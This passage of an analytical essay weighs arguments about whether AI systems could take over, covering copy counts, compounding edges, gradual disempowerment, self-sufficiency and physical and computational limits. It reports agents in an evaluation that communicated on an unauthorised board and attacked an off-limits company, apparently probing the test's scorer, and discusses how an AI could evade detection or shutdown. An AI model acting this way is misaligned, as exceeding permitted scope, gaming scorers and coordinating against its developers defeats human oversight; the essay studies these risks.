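Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no smarter than people could win by numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once a company has trained a human-level AI, it can therefore use the same computers to run a great many copies. If training took *C* operations and a copy needs *r* operations per second, the number of copies that the training budget could run for a year is

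*N* = *C* / (*r* × 3.15 × 10⁷),

because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With *C* = 10³⁰ and *r* = 10¹⁴, *N* is about 320 million. Karnofsky's own estimate was several hundred million, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, there would be about 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of Amodei's country of geniuses. Energy use provides a separate check on such numbers. jrincayc points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts and some supercomputers on 20 megawatts, so a supercomputer as energy-efficient as a brain could run the equivalent of a million brains. Existing computers may be far less efficient, so reaching that number may require better hardware.

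Some people expect many more AIs, and much more capable ones. In his interview with Ryan Greenblatt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the idea that human-level AIs would quickly lead to tens of billions of superintelligences, each better than the top human experts in every field. Karnofsky's argument requires only human-level ability, enough computers, and copies that work towards the same end.

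Karnofsky's last requirement is less certain than the arithmetic. Copies of a model have the same blind spots, so a problem that one can't solve may stop all of them. They also start on computers whose owners can switch them off. Karnofsky answers that they could earn or steal money, recruit human allies and set up their own servers somewhere safe. Criminals already do all of these things on a small scale, but servers for hundreds of millions of copies would be a major industrial project, which is hard to hide. The argument is strongest if companies already use the copies throughout the economy and nobody can switch them off without great loss.

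### Small advantages that add up

Another argument is that an AI needs only to be slightly but consistently better than its opponents. An online essayist illustrates this with a competitive video game, assuming that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A top player rated 14,000 is eight such steps above an average player rated 2,000, so the top player's odds of winning are 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. Much of this advantage comes from making fewer exploitable mistakes.

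The example shows that steady improvement leads to enormous odds, but a lead of eight steps isn't small. A simple betting model tests the claim about small advantages better. Two sides stake one unit on each of a long series of contests until one side has everything. If the AI wins each contest with probability *p* and starts with *a* of the *n* units in existence, its chance of winning everything is

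(1 − *k*ᵃ) / (1 − *k*ⁿ), where *k* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the AI wins each contest with probability *p* = 0.51 and both sides start with 100 units, it ends up with everything 98% of the time. If it starts with 10 units against humanity's 100, its chance of taking everything is about 33%, compared with 9% if the contests were even.

So a small edge can be decisive, but only if the contests continue. A casino makes money from a small edge because gamblers keep playing, though they could leave. People who noticed they were losing to an AI could likewise stop dealing with it, change the rules or unplug it. The model therefore applies best where stopping is difficult. For example, a firm that refused to use AI might lose its customers to firms that did.

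### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any AI planning a takeover or suddenly becoming much more capable. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and stories depend on people to retell them. If AIs fill more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests.

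Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AIs as its officials and police, could neglect its citizens further still. The process would also spread from one institution to another. Companies that grew rich from AI could pay for laws in their favour, and AI-written media could make those laws popular. Each step could be legal and profitable, and a country that refused might fall behind.

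Sceptics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If every AI did what its owner wanted, owners could tell their AIs to protect human influence, and AI advisers could warn voters of what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues don't think obedient AIs would be enough, because competition can force everyone into a result that nobody wants, as it does with pollution. But people have limited some kinds of pollution by agreement, so the outcome with AI depends on whether they agree on limits while they still have enough influence to enforce them.

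A takeover has to go against human wishes, so it is unclear whether this counts as one. In some versions, people object but can no longer reverse the change, which does count. In others, most people are content to the end. A definition based on takeover-capable AI would miss many of these cases, because they don't require any system that could defeat humanity in a contest.

### Keeping what they take

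In at least one respect, seizing control is easier than keeping it, because an attacker needs only one route to work, while a civilisation needs all its essential industries. Suppose that AIs have ten independent ways to seize power, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they then had a 95% chance of successfully running each of twenty essential industries, their chance of running all twenty would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real routes and industries aren't independent, but the example shows why AIs might be able to seize power and then ruin themselves.

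In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra turns this into a milestone, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". The AIs, together with their chips, robots and power supply, would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To stay powered, they would have to maintain the electricity grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it and etch the wafers into chips. Over time, they would face shortages, pollution from their own industry and geomagnetic storms, and would need new science to deal with them.

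The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still built and repaired all the power stations by hand, AIs capable of doing that work might not have the robots to start it. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage because she expects companies to automate AI production soon after they become able to. Her critics can point to any step in the production chain that they expect to take longer.

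AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, but they may not need to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people still did key physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked. Human rulers have likewise usually relied on others to grow their food. She therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. An AI that attempted a takeover earlier would presumably be trying to become more self-sufficient, and people could watch for signs of that.

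### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether AIs would coordinate without permission. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

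The agents fell well short of most definitions of ASI. Google DeepMind's threshold, for example, requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts in virtually every field, which no model of that time did. But hundreds of agents found a way to communicate, agreed on a target outside their task and acted against it. This supports one premise of Karnofsky's argument, that copies might work together against the wishes of the people running them. It also shows that a definition applied to each copy separately can mislead, because the danger came from the group.

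The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the inequality above, the defences term *D* was therefore lower than many people would have assumed.

But the attack is very far from a takeover. The agents were taking part in a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do, even though this target was off limits. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is a much narrower aim than lasting control. About 500 agents did not join. The agents all ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could act to contain them once it had identified the cause. Nothing in the incident suggests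 that they could have kept themselves running against determined opposition, let alone maintained a power grid. Although the incident is good evidence that AIs may cooperate in ways their developers forbid, we can infer little from it about how close they are to being able to take over.

### The charge of circularity

The obvious objection to defining ASI by the power to take over is that it makes "an ASI could take over" true by definition, like "a lethal dose could kill someone". Some writers openly include this conclusion in their definitions. The essayist who used the video game, for example, defines intelligence as whatever lets its holder choose what happens despite active opposition. The essayist concludes that building an AI more intelligent than all of humanity is the same as giving up control, with no further steps needed. This follows from the definition, but an AI could be far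 better than people at science and programming without being more "intelligent" in this sense, so the argument doesn't show that the systems companies are trying to build would have such power.

Other definitions include only part of the conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* defines ASI as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". A system that surpasses people in military capacity already has much of what a takeover needs. By contrast, Bostrom's definition is based on cognitive performance and leaves open whether the system would surpass people militarily. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, avoids the problem by stating only that sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and might be able to overpower it, either of which could turn out to be false.

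Advocates of takeover-based terms can accept the objection and reply that it misses the terms' purpose. It is true by definition that a lethal dose kills, but doctors still learn a lot by measuring how large a drug's lethal dose is and how much it varies with the patient and the treatment. Similarly, using the term "takeover-capable AI" is not itself a prediction. The open question is when such a system could exist, and people can look for evidence on that, such as how well AIs coordinate, how long they can operate without help and how quickly their developers notice.

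The reply works only if people keep to one meaning. Suppose someone defines superintelligence as AI able to take over, then cites a company's plan to build superintelligence by 2030 as evidence that a takeover will be possible by then. If the company means AI that outperforms experts, its plan isn't evidence for that claim. Few companies would announce a plan to build "takeover-capable AI", so using that term for the first meaning makes the difference easier to notice.

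Even if a definition based on takeover is used consistently, it is hard to estimate when AIs would meet it. Cotra considered forecasting when AIs could take over the world if they worked together, but found this too confusing, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. She instead forecasts when AIs could be self-sufficient if all the people were gone. She thinks AIs might reach this point within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not within ten. This milestone avoids some of the difficulty because forecasting a takeover also requires predicting how well people would resist.

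This is the main point on which Shlegeris disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. He has much sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built ASI with current techniques in a world like today's. But he expects powerful AIs to be in use well before ASI arrives, and researchers to have seen many of them misbehave. He thinks this period offers many chances to reduce the risk, and that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing in their book about why those chances wouldn't matter. They could help a great deal if people used the earlier AIs to find security flaws and study how AIs acquire bad goals. But people could also weaken the world's defences during this period by connecting AIs to weapons, banks and power grids because each connection was useful.

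## What physics, computation and chaos rule out

Defining a superintelligence as something that can do everything physically possible "and nothing more" requires an account of what is impossible. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists have identified many things that no mind could do, however intelligent, and have quantified some of these limits. Whether the limits help assess risk depends on how close they are to the abilities that people worry about.

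### Distance and heat

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, or 10 centimetres in one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor. This limit matters most for very fast minds. Suppose an AI thought a million times as fast as a person and ran in two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth. A signal would need at least 0.067 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres between them along the surface, and in that time each half of the AI would do more than 18 hours' worth of human thinking. The halves could still cooperate, as distant offices of a company do, but they could not share one up-to-date view of events.

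Computing also produces heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. Before the erasure, the memory might hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

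where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that drew one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, and worked exactly at this limit would erase

10⁹ / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Cooling the computer doesn't help on Earth. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved in pumping the heat out to surroundings at 300 kelvin. A computer in deep space could do better because its surroundings are already cold. Engineers could also avoid erasing bits. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for those steps, but nobody has yet built one that competes with ordinary chips.

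Ordinary chips are far from Landauer's limit. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, which is very roughly the number of logic gates it passes through, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. Newer chips are more efficient, but most of the gap remains.

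A similar comparison for the brain is much less certain, because it's unclear how much useful computation the brain does. It runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can't erase more than 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. It has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each might pass on one signal a second. If a signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second and is about 3.5 times as energy-efficient as the H100. If imitating one signal takes 1,000 operations, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient. A gigawatt of computing at Landauer's limit would match 3.5 trillion brains on the first assumption and 3.5 billion on the second. If brains already worked at the limit, it would still match about 50 million.

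### What a kilogram of matter could compute

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a piece of matter can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and Lloyd uses this theorem in *Computational capacity of the universe*. The limit depends on energy because each operation has to leave the system in a distinguishably different state, and a system with little energy changes state slowly.

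A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by *E* = *mc*². If a computer could use all of it, the theorem would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Seth Lloyd called this imaginary machine the "ultimate laptop" in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). An older figure, Bremermann's limit, is *mc*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. *Molecular Electronics*, which follows Lloyd's reasoning, gives his limit as 4*mc*²/*h*, four times Bremermann's.

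The ultimate laptop would be impractical. It would hold about 10³¹ bits in one litre at around a billion kelvin, and Lloyd compares it to "a small piece of the Big Bang". Its energy would equal that of a 21-megaton bomb. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, but light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres, so a bit would flip some three billion times before a signal arrived from the other side. Most of the computing would therefore have to be parallel. Compressing the computer would shorten the delays, but at a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres the kilogram would become a black hole, which could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

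The Bekenstein bound limits memory instead of speed. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits.

The Bekenstein bound for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The ultimate laptop has far less memory because it stores information in hot radiation, which is much less dense in information than the bound allows.

Gravity may impose stricter limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. It also considers a somewhat more realistic "Avogadro computer", which stores information in atomic nuclei and could do at most 10³⁹ operations a second. By the rough count above, an H100 processes about 10¹⁸ bits a second. Even if the limit for the ultimate laptop were a trillion times too high,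 the room above present chips would still be enormous.

Some feats are impossible even at these limits, and a few of them matter for security. A common type of encryption uses a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. If each guess erased just one bit, a gigawatt computer at Landauer's limit would take about 10⁴⁰ years to try them all. At one guess per operation, the ultimate laptop would take about 500 million times the age of the universe. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of keys in steps, but that is still far beyond any machine engineers know how to build. These limits protect only against guessing. Someone could still steal the key or find a flaw in the encryption that makes guessing unnecessary.

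### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a limit much closer to existing machines by comparing transistors with neurons. They estimate that a computer could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, allowing 1,000 consecutive transistor switches for each neural signal. If Anyone Builds It explains this allowance by starting with the simplest model of a brain, in which every neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. This model would run at the full speed of transistors, but it leaves out the varying strength of neural signals and couldn't learn.

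Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suppose that hundreds of transistors record each signal's strength and that this record has to change 1,000 times in sequence, as though 999 other influences acted on the signal along its way, each depending on the one before. They consider this estimate very generous because biological computation is mostly parallel. They also acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire.

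The argument considers time but not energy. If the brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, a machine doing the same work 10,000 times as fast would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹. With chips as efficient as the H100, this would take between 0.7 and 700 megawatts. One large reactor could therefore power a thousand such machines at the low end of the range, but only one at the high end. The speed is plausible either way, but the number of machines that could be run depends on how many operations the brain does, which neuroscience has not settled.

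### Why better measurement buys so little foresight

A fast mind with plenty of memory might still be unable to predict the future. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and all the forces of nature, and could therefore see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to this idea with chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for AI Impacts. They define a superintelligence much as a limit definition does, as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability while still obeying the laws of physics, and they argue that even this would forecast some things badly.

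In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is δ₀, then after time *t* it has grown to about δ₀*e*^(λ*t*), where the Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

A forecast's range grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the starting measurements. Making those measurements a million times more accurate extends the forecast by ln(10⁶), or about 13.8, e-folding times. An e-folding time is how long errors take to grow by a factor of about 2.72.

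Weather forecasts become worse than guesses from historical averages after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson. A simple model with invented numbers gives a similar result. If errors grow by a factor of e every 1.5 days and start 1,000 times smaller than the largest acceptable error, forecasts stay useful for 1.5 × ln(1,000), or about 10 days. Measurements a million times better would extend that to about 31 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms.

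A superintelligence couldn't remove the error entirely, because no instrument is perfectly precise and outside forces disturb every system. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, which chaos can amplify until its effects are visible. The statistics of a chaotic system are often easier to predict than its exact behavior. Weather records show how often it rains in Paris in April, for example, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

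Heninger and Johnson apply the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether chaos in a whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty enough to change what a person does. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. They also think chaos could make emulating a brain on an ordinary computer far more difficult, or impossible.

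The point about control holds only for precise control, which manipulation rarely requires. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI changed people's opinions more than expert persuaders did, without predicting what any participant would say next. Similarly, a swindler who sends a million messages needs to know only roughly how many people will answer. A brain emulation would have to think as well as the original, but it would not need to have the same thoughts at the same time. Chaos rules out reproducing those thoughts much more clearly than it rules out matching the original's ability.

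### Steering without a long forecast

Controlling a chaotic system often takes much less foresight than predicting it. A broom balanced upright on a palm falls within a second or two if the hand stays still, and no one could say long in advance which way it would fall. But a child can keep it up for minutes by watching it and moving the hand.

The same formula shows why. Suppose that a controller measures the system with error δ₀, corrects whatever deviation it finds, and repeats this after every interval τ. Between corrections the deviation grows to about

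δ₀*e*^(λτ).

If τ is one e-folding time, the deviation stays within about 2.7 times the measurement error, however long the process continues. Forecasting ten years ahead would require an extremely small δ₀, but steering for ten years requires only frequent corrections strong enough to cancel the deviation. Sensitivity can also help the controller, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

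People also make plans that don't depend on forecasts. A roof, for example, keeps out the rain whenever it falls. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that work in most of the futures it can't rule out.

To steer a chaotic system, though, a controller has to keep observing it and acting on it, because errors grow again once it loses contact. Chaos therefore limits an isolated AI that has to give all its advice in advance more than one with cameras, accounts and robots. If opponents cut an AI's access to a network, its influence over what happens there begins to decay. They can also deliberately make themselves hard to predict, for example by rolling dice to decide when to inspect a data centre. An AI that can't predict the dice would have to behave well all the time or accept some risk of being caught.

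### Hard problems and good answers

Some problems have a definite answer that is very laborious to find. In 3-SAT, for example, the task is to set *n* switches so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of them is in its named position. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but there are 2ⁿ combinations to search. Even the ultimate laptop, running for the age of the universe and checking one combination per operation, could try every combination for only about 227 switches.

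This suggests a severe limit on intelligence only if trying every combination is the best available method. Known algorithms need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps for n switches, which cuts the laptop's time for 227 switches to less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second. Engineers routinely solve problems with far more switches, because the conditions that describe a real circuit have a structure that software can exploit.

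P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean no such method exists. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported at the end of November that the question was still open, and that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use.

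A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't prevent machines from finding excellent answers either, because it concerns exact answers in the worst case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was at most 0.008% too long. The proof that his route was the shortest possible came in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

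Good approximations aren't always available, however. In a 3-SAT problem whose conditions each involve three different switches, random settings meet 7/8 of the conditions on average, because each condition fails in only one of eight cases. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than 7/8, even when some combination of settings meets every condition. This limit again applies only to the worst case, and problems in nature and business are seldom designed to be as hard as possible. People do design codes to be hard to break, so cryptography is the main field where computational hardness could hold back a superintelligence.

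### A supposed limit gives way

Landauer's principle follows from well-tested physics, but most limits in complexity theory rest on unproven assumptions. In October 2026, AI systems apparently refuted one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Proposed in 1999, it says that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in 2^(ε*n*) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, which would beat that bound for every ε when *n* is large enough. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that researchers had yet to verify the proofs independently, and that one professor was worried about roughly 50 of his papers.

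Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutation and adopt a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis. They find that most of the results that depended on the old one still hold with slightly smaller exponents, so the problems that people thought were hard still look hard.

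In practice, the refutation changes even less. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, estimates how large a problem must be before the new method beats the best older ones. Counting solutions when there are as many conditions as switches would take about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or 10¹²⁶. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm of the same general kind could beat the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. So a limit can be refuted mathematically without any machine gaining a new ability.

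AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs, from Anthropic and OpenAI, about a quantity called the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, although the determinant is easy to compute. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a day later OpenAI claimed to have proved that the fastest possible method for multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices takes about *N*^(9/4) steps. The method taught in schools takes about *N*³. If the proof is right, and ignoring constant factors, the best possible method would take about 1,000 times fewer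 steps for *N* = 10,000 (10⁹ instead of 10¹²). This limit is fairly close to current practice, unlike that of the ultimate laptop.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, now expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon. He is also "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back discoveries that affect cryptography, but says he is much less confident about what they are. According to Basu and Sabin, no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern encryption algorithm. Using cryptography to contain a very capable AI depends on assumptions of the same type as the one that failed in October, though not on that particular one.

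### Questions that no program can answer

For some questions, more time would not help. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. Suppose such a program, *H*, existed. A programmer could use it to write another program, *D*, which takes a program's text, runs *H* to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so *H* can't exist.

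Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A superintelligence therefore could not write a checker that determines, for every possible program, whether that program will ever delete a certain file. Kurt Gödel proved a related result about mathematics. If a computer can generate a consistent list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

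These theorems are about all programs and all statements. Engineers can often prove what one particular program will do, especially if they wrote it with that in mind. For example, it is easy to prove that a program will stop if it only repeats a simple step 100 times and then ends. The halting theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with *M* bits of memory has only 2^*M* states, so if it runs without outside input for more than that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. With even a kilobyte of memory, however, this check could take 2⁸¹⁹² steps, so the question may still be unanswerable in practice.

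### Whether any limit forbids a cure for ageing

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on an ASI into six groups and conclude that these limits don't easily settle whether an ASI could cure ageing. The table below goes through the groups one by one, which they don't do.

| Group of limits | Examples | Would it forbid a cure for ageing? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit, Bekenstein bound | No known law does, since bodies take in energy that they could use for repair |
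| Real time | Experiments on organisms that nobody can simulate accurately | No, but testing a cure could take many years |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that need too much space or energy | Possibly, if the cure means repairing trillions of cells without harming them |
| Ignorance and imperfect control | Measurements of finite precision | Only if the cure requires more detail about a body than instruments can supply |
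| Complexity theory | P versus NP | Worst-case results alone can't show this |
| Logic | Halting problem, Gödel's theorems | No, since a cure has to work on human bodies, not on every conceivable system |

A problem that complexity theory classes as hard can still be solvable in most cases that arise in practice. Finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. Natural selection removes proteins that fold too slowly to function, so the worst cases rarely occur in living things.

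Biology offers some evidence that a cure for aging is possible. Every baby grows from cells whose ancestors have been dividing for billions of years, so physics permits living matter to renew itself for a very long time. But this renewal happens by making new bodies, and it doesn't show that anyone could renew an adult brain while preserving its memories. To find out, researchers would have to learn what goes wrong in old cells and which changes they can reverse.

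### The room between people and the limits

Some writers draw more reassurance from physical law. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a superintelligence would still need an energy industry, with heat engines that obey the Carnot limit and networks to carry the power, so its inventions might look familiar. The post compares this to chess, where the program AlphaZero plays far better than any person yet rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. The post also estimates that starting without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to 1,500, so it would lose to a grandmaster rated about 2,500. This estimate extrapolates from the value of a piece between equal players, which may not hold when the players are so unequal.

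A reader replied that Go looks different. Machines have no advantage over a careful person at noughts and crosses, a large one at chess and apparently a more surprising one at Go, so the advantage may grow with the range of possible strategies. The physical world allows more strategies than any board game. But it also has missing information and slow experiments, which Go lacks, and three games are weak evidence of a trend.

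Known physics is compatible with both views. Amodei's country of geniuses would do as much thinking as about 10 million people. A computer using a gigawatt at Landauer's limit would match at least 50 million brains, even on the assumption least favourable to machines. Physics therefore allows his country and much larger ones, but these limits don't show whether such countries could defeat an army or win an election. A physical limit settles a dispute about risk only when a particular attack would have to violate it, as guessing a 256-bit key would.

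## Whether takeover follows from physical possibility

No known law of physics prevents an AI from taking control of the world. Combined with a limit definition, this seems to prove that a superintelligence could do it:

1. An ASI can do whatever is physically possible.
2. Taking over the world is physically possible.
3. So an ASI can take over the world.

The conclusion follows only if "possible" means the same thing throughout. If it means "not forbidden by the laws of physics", the claim about takeover is easy to accept, since physics allows machines that would outmatch all the world's armies, and the claim about ASI is true by definition. But the conclusion then applies only to systems that meet the definition, and nobody has shown that such a system will ever exist. The argument therefore tells us nothing about the AI systems we actually face.

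"Possible" could instead mean reachable for a particular agent in its actual circumstances. An ideal mind on a sealed computer could then do everything possible, because very little is reachable from there. In this sense, the claim that takeover is possible is the one that needs support, and physics can't provide it. The argument looks like a proof only if we accept the claim about takeover in the physical sense and then read the conclusion in the practical sense.

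In the notation introduced earlier, takeover belongs to *P*, the set of tasks that physics permits. Assessing the risk requires knowing whether it also belongs to *S*, the set that a particular system could complete. Heninger and Johnson note that anything that limits their ideal superintelligence also limits every less intelligent system. But a particular system may be unable to complete a task that physics permits, so a task in *P* may be outside *S*. Limit definitions are therefore more useful for ruling takeover scenarios out than for showing that they could happen.

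The argument from physical possibility to takeover needs a further premise, and careful writers supply one. *If Anyone Builds It* starts from what physics permits but then appeals to history, including the conquistadors. That appeal could be mistaken, so it adds a substantive claim to the argument. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* found much more writing on whether people will build dangerous AI than on how such an AI would win. Nintil suggests this is because anyone who takes it as an axiom that the AI will find a way has no need to ask how.

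Physical possibility does not establish that someone will build a system close enough to the limit, or that the system could take over from its starting position before anyone stops it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) similarly separates how capable AI could become from how easily it could acquire that capability.

A slow takeover plan is risky for an AI because people have more time to discover and stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have a 4% chance of doing so each month. A six-month plan would have a 78% chance of not being stopped (0.96⁶), but a five-year plan would have only a 9% chance (0.96⁶⁰). The length of a plan therefore matters almost as much as whether physics allows it, unless the AI can act openly. It might be able to if its owners were happy to pay for the factories that it would later use against them.

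### Several systems at the limit

The definition has another problem if there is more than one ASI. The argument above implies that each of them can gain sole control of the world, but at most one can have it.

If *n* systems try to gain sole control, their chances of success therefore satisfy

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ 1,

and the average chance is at most 1/*n*. Ten evenly matched systems would each have at most a 10% chance, however intelligent they all were. The total could be well below 1, since the contest might end in deadlock. Preventing every takeover is also physically possible, so by the same reasoning an ASI that protected people could do that too. To avoid contradicting itself, the definition has to say that an ASI can do whatever is physically possible *unless an equally capable opponent prevents it*. Whether there is such an opponent is a fact about the world, which no definition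 of the AI can settle.

The newsletter Understanding AI expects a "pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than a single system that rules everything. A reader agreed, and added that by the time a superintelligence arrives, other AIs may have repaired the flaws it would need to break into computers. The reader said people often imagine it arriving in today's world, where it can break in freely.

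This is a good reason to doubt that any particular system would end up with everything, but it is much less reassuring about people's chances. Rival systems could divide the world between them, as the European empires divided Africa, or people might not survive the contest. Equal intelligence also doesn't guarantee equal odds. If one system controlled most of the data centres before its rival was switched on, the rival might never be able to compete.

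### "Intelligence is not magic"

The opposite mistake is to infer from the limits of physics that a superintelligence would do nothing very strange. Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025) counters this with examples of people who have done things most of us would have called impossible. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from photographs, identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Magnus Carlsen has played chess blindfolded against ten people.

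Expertium considers two other examples especially relevant to controlling an AI. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss used only a telephone to persuade two armed bank robbers to surrender.

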